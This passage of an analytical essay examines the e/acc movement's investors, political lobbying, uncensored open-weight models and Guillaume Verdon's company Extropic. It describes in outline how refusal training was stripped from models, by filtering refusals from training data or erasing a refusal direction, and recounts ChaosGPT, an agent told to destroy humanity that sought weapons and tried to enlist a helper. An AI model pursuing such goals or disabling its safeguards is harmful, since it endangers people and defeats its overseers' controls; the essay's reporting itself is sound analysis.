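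Safe Superintelligence is the most relevant of them here. Someone who wanted AI to benefit humans would have more reason to fund a company that put safety first than someone indifferent to human survival would. But the company also plans to build superintelligence, which an indifferent investor would want, and its founder's reputation was enough to attract investors who had no view on human survival.

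A company's purpose and its effects have to be considered separately, as with Character.AI, which an adherent's firm funded. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. The company later stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. If the allegation is right, the product did terrible harm, although the company had built it to keep people talking, not to hurt them.

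In 2020 Andreessen Horowitz also led an investment in Anduril, which makes drones and other military systems that can operate with little human control. Some of Anduril's products are meant to kill people, but funding them doesn't show hostility to humanity. Anduril sells to the United States and its allies, which want to defeat particular enemies and protect their own citizens. The investment came two years before e/acc existed, so the movement can't have inspired it.

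Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* gives a simpler explanation for what investors such as Andreessen do, arguing that Silicon Valley's philosophies "all happen to align with their adherents becoming disgustingly wealthy". It asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided they could not justify their fortunes. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats such investments as proof of benevolence. If Andreessen would have bought the same shares without any philosophy, his purchases are weak evidence of whether he values human survival, and it is also harder to blame the doctrine for the investments that critics dislike.

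### Garry Tan and Y Combinator

Tan has run Y Combinator since 2023. It takes on start-ups in groups and gives each one money and advice in return for a share of the company. It has funded more than 5,000 since 2005, so a few examples can show only the kinds of start-up it supports.

ED1TH is making 25-gram glasses that put an AI assistant in front of the wearer's eyes. According to Y Combinator's *ED1TH* profile, the assistant reads the owner's email, runs their calendar and displays directions. The glasses would appeal to someone who expects people to merge with machines, but also to someone who only wants help finding their way. Another company, Bayesline, sells what Y Combinator describes as a financial analytics suite to hedge funds and other institutional investors, and its product has no obvious bearing on human survival.

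Thesis comes closer to what safety researchers fear. One of its founders writes in Y Combinator's *Thesis* profile that the company "will automate AI research". It plans to give researchers an autonomous laboratory that searches for better machine-learning models. If AI systems could improve their successors without much human help, their abilities might grow faster than people could learn to control them. But the founders present the product as a tool for human researchers, and they hope it will lead to the next AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and has been useful in biology. A company like this could contribute to a disaster even if nobody working there wanted one.

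In late 2024 Artisan, another Y Combinator company, put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Artisan sells software that finds potential customers and writes sales emails to them, and its chief executive admitted he chose the slogan to provoke. The software could put salespeople out of work, which is a real harm, but Artisan's plans are limited to sales.

LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people that volunteers help maintain, also lists Tan among the owners of Verdon's company, Extropic. The same entry includes Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, and two founders of the AI company Cohere. This entry needs confirmation from a company record. Even if it is right, these investors could think Extropic's chips might sell without sharing Verdon's opinions about the biological substrate.

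### People with the label in their profiles

People further from the founders have weaker links to the movement. The New Atlantis does not specify whether Chris Prucha, Ciaran Lee or Jim O'Neill had adopted the label. Prucha co-founded Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and Lee co-founded Intercom, which makes customer service software. O'Neill once ran the SENS Research Foundation, a charity that funds research into the diseases of ageing. If O'Neill is an adherent, his work there is some of the best evidence of human benefit in the group, since the charity's purpose was to keep people alive. However, he took on that work before the movement began.

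Mindplex's *At All Costs* (2024) includes Martin Shkreli among those who marked their support for e/acc in their Twitter profiles. In 2023 he launched Dr. Gupta, a chatbot that answers medical questions, which is the kind of product a believer in human benefit would build. But Shkreli is best known for raising the price of Daraprim, a drug for a dangerous parasitic infection, from $13.50 to $750 a tablet in 2015. People can sell medicine or medical advice without caring much about patients, so a product like Dr. Gupta is weak evidence of its maker's character.

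The "e/acc" label can mean several things. Daniel Bashir, a machine-learning engineer, told Studio Dirt that people who feel close to the movement strongly identify as "builders" or founders. When they put "e/acc" in a profile, they may mean little more than that they start companies and dislike being told to stop. Studio Dirt also quotes a joke that the label is "pronouns for tech people". Counting profiles therefore includes people who have never read the *Notes* and misses people who fully agree with it but don't use the label.

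### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. After that, the developer cannot take them back or see what people do with them. Verdon wants AI spread widely so that no single party can dominate, and open-weight models serve that aim more directly than anything Extropic sells.

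In August 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for developers of open-source AI, and asked for no share of their projects. The recipients included Nous Research, a group that adapts open-weight models; Teknium, a pseudonymous co-founder of Nous; and Eric Hartford, who was known for "uncensored" models. Teknium has used the tag "e/λ", one of many variations on "e/acc", which suggests sympathy with the movement but is weaker evidence than "e/acc" itself would be. Hartford's grant shows that an adherent's firm wanted his work to continue, but doesn't show that he is an adherent.

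If an adherent has turned an AI against people, it is most likely an uncensored model, because the makers of these models deliberately remove a safety measure. Companies usually train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. In 2023 Hartford explained how he undid this training. He took a public collection of example conversations, deleted those in which the assistant refused or moralised, and trained a model on the rest. He argued that people should decide what the software on their own computers does, and that no single culture's values should govern every model. When he later released a series of models called Dolphin, he warned that they would comply even with unethical requests and advised anyone offering them to the public to add safeguards.

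Removing refusals has since become easier. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activity inside language models during harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave them a single direction in each model's internal space. When they erased that direction, all 13 open-weight chat models they tested largely stopped refusing. The models still did what users asked, and the procedure gave them no new aim.

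An uncensored model differs from an AI built to act against people. If a user asks for a lasagne recipe, an uncensored model gives one, as an ordinary chatbot would, whereas a model trained to injure its users might add something poisonous. The uncensored model may try to help a user who asks how to make the poison, but the user has chosen the victim. Nous Research also distinguished between kinds of request when it tested Hermes 4, a model it released in 2025. It counted compliance as success for most kinds, but counted refusal as success for a few, including requests involving harm to children.

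None of this makes uncensored models safe. If one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, a model with ten million users has about ten who might ask it for help. The danger depends on how much the model can add to what those people could find or work out themselves, and that amount will grow as models improve. A developer who releases such a model may think the benefits to everyone else are worth the risk, or may not care about the victims. We can't tell which from the published files, because they are the same in both cases.

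### The search for a counterexample

There is no public record of a known adherent releasing, or trying to build, an AI meant to kill or displace humanity. The closest case is Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal, a language model that posted on X. Andy Ayrey, an artist and programmer in New Zealand, trained it in 2024, partly on strange conversations between chatbots, and approved its posts. These included crude jokes, promotion of an invented religion and stated wishes for money and independence. Andreessen talked to it that July and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, which he described as an unconditional research grant. Later that year, someone else created a cryptocurrency based on the religion. Truth Terminal promoted it, and the coins were soon worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper.

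A person worried about losing control of AI would probably not give money to a program that said it wanted to be free. Andreessen seems to have found the exchange funny and the experiment interesting, which suggests he was relaxed about the risk, consistent with his view that machines do not want anything. It does not suggest that he wanted Truth Terminal to hurt anyone, and Ayrey did not design any part of the project to do so.

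ChaosGPT is an example of an openly hostile project. An anonymous person made it in April 2023 by giving five goals to Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model plan a task, search the web, save notes and start helper agents. The goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The maker let the program run without needing approval at each step and posted a video of the result.

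ChaosGPT began by searching for the most destructive weapons. It found an article about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and saved a note about it. It then started a helper agent to do more research on weapons, but the helper refused, and ChaosGPT could not persuade it. ChaosGPT never obtained a weapon or hurt anyone, but it did post on Twitter about the wickedness of human beings, and attracted thousands of followers before Twitter suspended the account.

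The language models of 2023 were poor at carrying out long plans, and ChaosGPT had access to little more than a search engine and a Twitter account. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone gave the same five goals to a current model with better tools. The episode does show that a hostile person needed no special model or philosophy to try. The maker combined a free program with a commercial language model, and that model's training against harmful requests probably made the helper refuse.

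Nothing public connects ChaosGPT's maker to e/acc. Its goals are a poor match for Verdon's views, since he said he would rather die than allow an AI to dominate the world. An adherent could still have made it as a joke, but the maker could also have wanted to show that AI was dangerous or to get people to watch the video. We know about ChaosGPT only because its maker wanted an audience. Someone who seriously meant such a project to succeed would have good reason to keep it private, where a survey of profiles, portfolios and published models would not find it.

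## Lobbying, deregulation and government money

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $116 million to political campaigns in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Andreessen has endorsed e/acc, but he and Horowitz also own shares in many companies that could lose money under new laws, so the size of their donations doesn't show that the movement's ideas motivated them. The political group most closely tied to e/acc's founders is much less conspicuous.

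### The Alliance for the Future

Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer who writes a newsletter about AI, founded the Alliance for the Future in Washington in 2024 to oppose what it called "the escalating panic around AI". Its *About Us* page lists three board members: Guillaume Verdon; Perry Metzger, the chairman, who runs an unannounced AI start-up; and Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America.

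The Alliance is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of American non-profit that can lobby and does not have to name its donors. It opposed new agencies and licences for AI and wanted more money for open-source developers. The group requests donations in its manifesto but gives no budget there, so it is unclear how much it has spent.

The Alliance's main principle is that governments should ban harmful acts, such as fraud, and leave the technology alone. This works well enough for fraud, because police can catch a fraudster afterwards and the punishment deters others. But it is a poor safeguard when a single offence could kill a great many people, which is why governments license explosives as well as forbidding murder. The Alliance also argued that AI is a set of methods, like statistics, and that a department to license it would end up supervising every company in the economy. That would be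 a good objection to a law covering everyone who uses AI, but the bill the Alliance fought in California covered very few developers.

By March 2026 the Alliance's website listed Chau as a former executive director and named no successor, though it still described the group as "new". The Alliance may have become inactive, but an out-of-date website is weak evidence of that.

### California's SB 1047

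Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version applied to developers who used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spent more than $100 million to train a model, and to anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting such a model on a large scale. It would have required them to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down any copy they controlled. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care helped cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

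Reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, which hardly any start-up could spend on one model. That estimate assumes a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, which would need about 69 million hours at $2 an hour.

The Alliance nonetheless told its supporters that the bill would create an "unaccountable Frontier Model Division" with police powers, which could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* called these claims false. The early drafts did create a Frontier Model Division, and they required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. A developer could therefore have gone to prison for lying to the state, but not for doing research. Wiener dropped both the division and the perjury clause that August.

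Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which Garry Tan runs, also opposed the bill, mostly on behalf of small companies. Their best argument was that it could hurt start-ups indirectly. Many start-ups build products on open-weight models that Meta and other large companies give away. If a large company could be liable for what strangers did with its weights, it might stop publishing them, and the start-ups would lose the models they relied on. This worry was reasonable, though the size of the effect would have depended on how courts interpreted "reasonable care".

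OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. It is unclear how much all the opponents spent on this one bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. An effective accelerationist would be unlikely to object that a bill regulated too few models. Newsom may have had other reasons, including the lobbying and a wish to keep AI companies in California, but the companies he had most reason to please would have opposed the bill even if e/acc had never existed.

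In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In November 2026 voters elected Wiener to the US House of Representatives.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Within the network, American Mission supports Republicans and Think Big supports Democrats. A related non-profit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

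The network wants Congress to replace differing state AI laws with one national framework. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025. According to HR NEWS, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million that year.

Leading the Future's best-known success came in June 2026, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat him. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, spent $15 million supporting him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures and reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole campaign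 and Public First more than $63 million.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. This 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence of the network's power because many of the candidates were running in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, uses Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, to explain how such a record comes about. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Small donations to likely winners don't change who sits in Congress, although they improve a committee's record and may earn it some gratitude.

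Leading the Future did poorly in competitive races. In South Carolina, it and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who both lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

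Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, writes that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's 41 victories out of 48 unless Stan's count leaves out candidates the network supported only in the primaries, where it had concentrated its money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal spending records a few days before the election and found that only 5 per cent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

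Some of the winning candidates may not support the policies their donors want. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. He then supported state AI regulations that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says that AI "could also destroy our kids".

The defeat of Bores also hurt the industry's political effort. After OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said he would give no more. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who wants a better kind of accelerationism, had already warned that spring that the industry's super PACs were producing "an air of anti-tech defiance" instead of fear. In *Failing the Future*, he concluded that accelerationists were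 losing ground and needed to moderate.

### Federal law against state law

The largest political aim Andreessen Horowitz shares with the rest of the industry is federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026.

The first big attempt was a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans began circulating new language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, and in December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group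 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out this sequence.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration has had some effect by other means. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans. The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

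The House came closer to a compromise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. The bill would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

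Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that federal law would set a minimum and stronger state protections would still apply. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. A federal minimum would give companies much less than they asked for, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules when doing business there.

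Any strong bill will be hard to pass. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block most laws. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Trump dislikes anything that might hinder the industry, and in September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recounts. Leading the Future may therefore find it easier to block new federal rules than to obtain the pre-emption it was founded to win. Until Congress acts, state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

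### What e/acc added

The industry had ordinary reasons to want one national rulebook. A company that sells the same product in 50 states saves money if it has to satisfy only one regulator. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, has made this case independently of e/acc. Its president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington panel on 1 December that conflicting rules burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The association's economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster growth, though the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

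Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces Leading the Future's tactics and staff to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in Washington, and in particular to the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Andreessen Horowitz also helped pay for that campaign, when its cryptocurrency investments were at stake.

If e/acc's doctrine had shaped the lobbying, some of its distinctive ideas ought to appear in the arguments.

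| Subject | In the lobbying | In the founding newsletter posts |
|---|---|---|
| National strength | America must stay ahead of its rivals, above all China | States compete for resources, but the argument gives no reason to favour America |
| Small companies | Complicated rules protect large firms from new competitors | Competition and variation speed up adaptation |
| Open source | Free models spread power, save money and let outsiders find faults | Variation and decentralised control support it |
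| Ordinary people's lives | AI will remove dull paperwork and raise prosperity | "Human flourishing" is one of four goals |
| Posthuman successors | Absent | The *Notes* expect intelligence to leave biology behind |

The arguments about small companies and open source fit the doctrine well, but people made them long before 2022 without mentioning entropy. The argument about national strength fits less well. Someone who took the *Notes* literally would care how much intelligence the world had, and would mind a Chinese lead only if it meant less growth or more central control. Verdon fears authoritarian government, so he has a reason to prefer an American lead, but it comes from his politics rather than the doctrine.

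The Alliance's manifesto contradicts the doctrine. It quotes the investor Peter Thiel's warning against the idea that technology has "a momentum or will of its own", and promises a future that is "more vitally human". By contrast, Verdon calls progress inevitable, and the *Notes* appeal to the "will of the universe". Transformer wrote that Verdon "has said that he is indifferent to the idea of human extinction", but didn't quote him. In his recorded interviews, he expresses indifference to what minds are made of, which is a weaker claim.

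Lobbyists choose arguments they expect to work, and a promise of posthuman successors would win few votes in Congress. The absence of that promise from the lobbying is therefore weak evidence about what Verdon or anyone else on the board privately believes. It is better evidence about what persuaded politicians, who are very unlikely to have been swayed by an argument nobody made to them.

The movement may still have helped in ways harder to measure. It gave people in technology a friendly label for opposing regulation, and Andreessen's public enthusiasm may have encouraged other donors. But Brockman and most of the other large donors have no known tie to e/acc. Of these efforts, only the Alliance seems unlikely to have existed without the movement, and it has no clear victory of its own.

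### Extropic and the Commerce Department

Verdon has also sought government money. On 29 July 2026 Extropic announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times its seed round. The money would come from an office that funds semiconductor research under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law meant to bring chip-making back to the United States. The letter is not binding, and the two sides still have to negotiate a contract. Extropic would have to reach agreed milestones to receive the funds.

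The first part of the project is to get clusters of Z1 chips running and test them on generative AI. Extropic hopes the clusters will be large enough for experiments that a GPU could not practically simulate. The second part is Z1.5, a revised chip that an American foundry would make. Extropic's chips don't need the smallest transistors, so older factories can make them, and the United States has spare capacity in such factories. The company has had two versions of its X0 test chip made at two different factories and reports that both worked, so moving the design to a new foundry is a reasonable plan.

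In 2023 Verdon wanted a "separation of AI and state", and the *Notes* criticize central control. Unlike a regulation, a grant is voluntary, but the argument in the *Notes* about poor information applies to both. An official choosing which chip designs to fund has to rely on reports from below and may back the wrong designs. The milestones would also give the department some influence over what Extropic builds. In its introduction to Verdon's December 2024 interview, Reason had described the company as working to keep artificial general intelligence beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

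In its announcement, Extropic argues that partnerships between government and business built Silicon Valley, and that federal programmes were the first large customers for integrated circuits. This is true. In the early 1960s, the Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman missile used integrated circuits when the chips were too expensive for almost anyone else, and those orders helped manufacturers lower their prices.

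Buying chips is not quite the same as funding their development, though. NASA and the Air Force needed circuits that worked in a particular machine, and could switch suppliers if one failed. The Commerce Department would be paying to develop a chip for which nobody has yet shown a large market. Robert Noyce, who co-invented the integrated circuit, was happy to sell to the military but wary of letting it pay for his company's research. The history supports Verdon's claim that government can help a new kind of chip, but an order for finished Z1s would be closer to the precedent.

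He has a better defence in the doctrine's own terms. Nvidia's GPUs dominate AI computing, and private investors tend to fund designs that resemble what already sells. If public money keeps unusual designs alive, it adds to the variation the *Notes* praise. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of that day's "compute supply chain investments" in the plural, which suggests the department was not backing Extropic alone.

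In the announcement, Verdon writes of "exponential acceleration", but also of helping to "return the United States to compute dominance", and the company promises cheaper AI and "the prosperity of every American". The announcement does not mention posthuman successors, and the word "substrate" appears twice, both times referring to computer hardware.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow improvements in its most capable models whenever safeguards could not keep up. He had thought similar proposals made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as coherent agents. He now argued an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could substantially reduce the risk. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Musk wrote, "Dario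 is right." In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), who thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, criticised this position as too timid in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

It is unclear how e/acc's founders responded to either essay. Verdon told Manifold in July, before Amodei and Altman endorsed a slowdown, that he preferred no AI regulation for now, but he may have changed his mind since. Leading the Future carried on as before. Four days after Amodei's first essay, it announced $2 million in support for Republican Senate candidates, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, and its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of "embracing innovation". Because the committee has many donors, its actions don't establish Andreessen's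 views, let alone Verdon's.

People outside the movement made arguments similar to those of its adherents. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, replied to Amodei. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed his reply, considering whether product liability is enough to make AI companies careful and how many cures for cancer would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. Verdon had relied on liability in his conversation with Fridman, and Andreessen had counted the deaths that delay would cause.

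Venkatesh Rao, a writer on technology, took the opposite side in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which he published that September. Its subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying about doing things carefully to avoid redoing them. Rao has no known tie to e/acc, but an accelerationist who expected more accidents to bring more restrictions could support Amodei's proposal without giving up any of their goals. By November, after a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks and a revolt against new data centres, two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

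## Doctrine, provocation or branding

Guillaume Verdon has written that intelligence will have to leave the human body behind, and he works on chips that draw random samples using very little electricity. There are three plausible explanations for the gap between his writing and his work. He may believe what he wrote and see the chips as a way of acting on it. He may have exaggerated to get a reaction. Or the philosophy may work as advertising, making him and his company better known than a hardware start-up would normally be. These explanations lead to different predictions about what he would do when the talk becomes inconvenient.

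| Situation | If he believes it | If he is provoking people | If he is building a brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim starts to cost him support | He keeps making it | He keeps making it while people react, and calls it a joke if the cost becomes serious | He softens it or drops it |
| He speaks to a different audience | He changes his vocabulary but not his claims | He makes the wildest claims where there is a crowd to shock | He makes the claims that the audience likes |
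| Doctrine and profit conflict | He gives up some profit | Either choice would fit | He follows the profit |

### The call to build

The best evidence that Verdon means what he says is an instruction in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where Jezos and bayeslord write that "directly working on technologies" to move intelligence off biology is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. A physicist who believed this in 2022 might well have started a hardware company. Extropic closed its summer 2026 announcement by inviting readers to help "build the ultimate substrate for intelligence". On this reading, there is hardly any gap between e/acc's doctrine and Extropic's work. Jezos and bayeslord wanted new materials for minds to run on, which Extropic is trying to make, and they never asked anyone to make an AI that harms people.

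Verdon has also explained the chips in the doctrine's terms. He told Fridman that AI hardware depended on a few companies, such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that anyone who took control of one of them could control the field. He wanted to "explode the variance" of ways to build such hardware, and to pack more computing into less space so that AI could run everywhere, not only in large data centres. e/acc recommends variation and decentralised control for companies and governments too, so his work on chips was consistent with what he advised others to do.

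AI already runs on a non-biological substrate, which is a problem for this reading. Extropic wants developers to "hasten the migration of models to the more power-efficient thermodynamic computing substrate", which means moving them from one kind of silicon chip to another. This is a step towards the future in the *Notes* only if today's chips use too much energy for intelligence to keep growing or to spread beyond the Earth. Extropic does argue something like this. It warns that progress in AI will level off if the industry keeps its present hardware, and complains that designs for data centres in space need solar panels and radiators the size of football fields.

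But the argument for thermodynamic computing is about energy, and it could persuade someone who had never thought about posthuman successors. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) describes the company's founding decision as a bet "that energy would become the limiting factor for AI scaling". Verdon also gave Fridman a practical reason, saying that he and his colleagues found that continually removing noise from a quantum computer took too many resources, so they looked for a machine that could use noise instead. Quanta Magazine lists low power consumption and low heat as the attractions of thermodynamic computing in general, and quotes a physicist from Normal Computing, which adopted the approach without e/acc's philosophy.

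One sentence in the company's first funding announcement fits the doctrine poorly. Extropic (2023) imagined a computer so efficient that people could spread generative AI across the world while "circumventing the need to massively scale energy production". The first of the four goals in the founders' newsletter was to increase the energy that humanity harnesses. Verdon probably wants both efficient computing and abundant energy, but he justified the company to the public as a way to reduce the need for new energy production.

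He may also have thought of the machine long before he thought of the doctrine. In December 2023 he told Fridman that the idea for "the type of computer I'm building now" had come to him about eight years earlier. If he remembered the date correctly, that was around 2015, some seven years before the *Notes*. So Verdon could sincerely believe every line of the *Notes* and still have started Extropic because he liked the physics and expected electricity to run short.

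### Jokes that became serious

e/acc's name is a parody, and its founders have admitted that they were trolling effective altruists. Verdon has since described the humour as a method. He told Fridman that the movement used "meta-irony", which leaves people unsure whether a speaker is serious, and gave the example of calling thermodynamics a god. The jokes were camouflage, he said, because people who care about their status find it hard to "argue with a cartoon frog". The founders also designed their posts for "high memetic fitness", meaning that readers would want to pass them on. Jezos called the result a "memetic optimism virus".

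Verdon made much the same point to Forbes when he said that an ideology must be designed to go viral. Santiago Cortés reports that in the same interview Verdon called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and said the intensity of the Jezos account was "what gets algorithmically amplified". He was in effect warning people not to take all his posts literally.

Verdon had already run a business on similar lines, dealing in non-fungible tokens (NFTs). An NFT is a record on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, of who owns something, often a digital picture. Deca's *UTG Quantum* lists a 2021 work by Verdon, "Quantum Dreams", described there as the first NFT art made by running quantum neural networks on a real quantum computer. According to Forbes, his NFT business began as an April Fools' joke. He called it "meta-ironic" and later "post-ironic", meaning that it looks like a joke but its maker is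 serious. Deana, who writes for the Boys Club newsletter *Malware*, reported that he used the profits to fund his AI start-up.

If the NFTs are a guide, Verdon often tries out an idea as a joke, sees how people respond, and commits to it if they like it. e/acc similarly began as what bayeslord called "a joke label" and became a position that Verdon has defended for hours at a time.

His talk of camouflage also implies that there was something to hide. He told Fridman that the founders would "sneak in deep truths" among the memes, so by his own account the humour was a way of presenting beliefs he held. That account deserves some suspicion, since he gave it just after Forbes had named him, when he had a company to protect and good reason to make his old posts seem serious. But if he had been trying to escape embarrassing posts, he would more naturally have said that he was joking than that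 the jokes disguised his real beliefs.

Some of his other remarks do suggest deliberate exaggeration. He told Fridman in the same interview that he had wanted a movement opposed to the mainstream in order to "shift the dynamic range of opinions". He thought the best balance between central and local control was "always somewhere in the middle", and said he would probably support AI safety work if nobody else were doing it. A seller who wants £80 for a chair may ask for £100, and a buyer who knows this will expect to pay less. Readers should probably discount Verdon's posts against regulation in the same way, and by 2026 he was indeed willing to consider some regulation.

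There is less reason to discount what he wrote about biology. An extreme opening bid can help in arguments over how quickly to develop AI or how many rules to impose, because people can compromise on those questions. Someone who only wanted lighter rules could have stopped at calling his opponents "doomers". It is hard to see what he would gain by adding that intelligence should leave the human body, since that claim frightens people who might otherwise agree with him about regulation.

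The idea of hyperstition makes it harder still to separate belief from provocation. The term comes from Nick Land's circle and means an idea that helps make itself true when people believe it. Verdon told Fridman that both pessimism and optimism about the future work this way, so he had felt some responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism". Someone who sincerely thinks this has a reason to exaggerate, because a more exciting version of the future will attract more people to build it. Evidence that Verdon planned his posts to spread therefore doesn't show that he disbelieved them.

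The best evidence that Verdon is not merely being provocative is that he has repeated the physics under his own name for years. In 2024, Reason spent about five minutes of its interview on whether he was really building a conduit for a "thermodynamic god", and later returned to e/acc's philosophical foundations. In 2026, the Manifold interview spent almost 23 minutes on the movement's "physics framework". Its host, Hsu, is a physicist and could be expected to notice a bluff. The argument has serious faults, but Verdon probably would not have discussed statistical mechanics with an expert for that long if he were joking.

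Verdon may have come to believe more of it over time. He told Fridman that he at first thought of Jezos as a separate character, and he compared anonymous posting to a school debate, where students argue an assigned side. Then people who met him began to tell him that he was Beff, and he wondered whether they were right. He said that the two identities had started to merge before Forbes connected them. Many people who argue for a position long enough persuade themselves, so a post that was half a joke in 2022 could describe his real opinion a year or two later.

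### The company and the persona

Branding is an obvious suspicion because the movement and Verdon's company are almost the same age. Verdon told Fridman that he wrote the manifesto with bayeslord "around the same time as I founded this company". He also said his work on chips had influenced the texts. He was using thermodynamics both to design devices and to understand society, which he called "a synergy between my two identities".

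After Forbes publicly linked Extropic to the movement, the company borrowed the movement's style. Its funding announcement, published three days after the article, was written as a "transmission from the future". The company said that it was "wielding the techno-capital machine" and designing a supercomputer "like an alien would". BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* called the post "cryptic" and noted that it explained little about the technology. Extropic's later writing is more technical, but in 2026 the company still invited programmers to join an "algorithmic rebellion".

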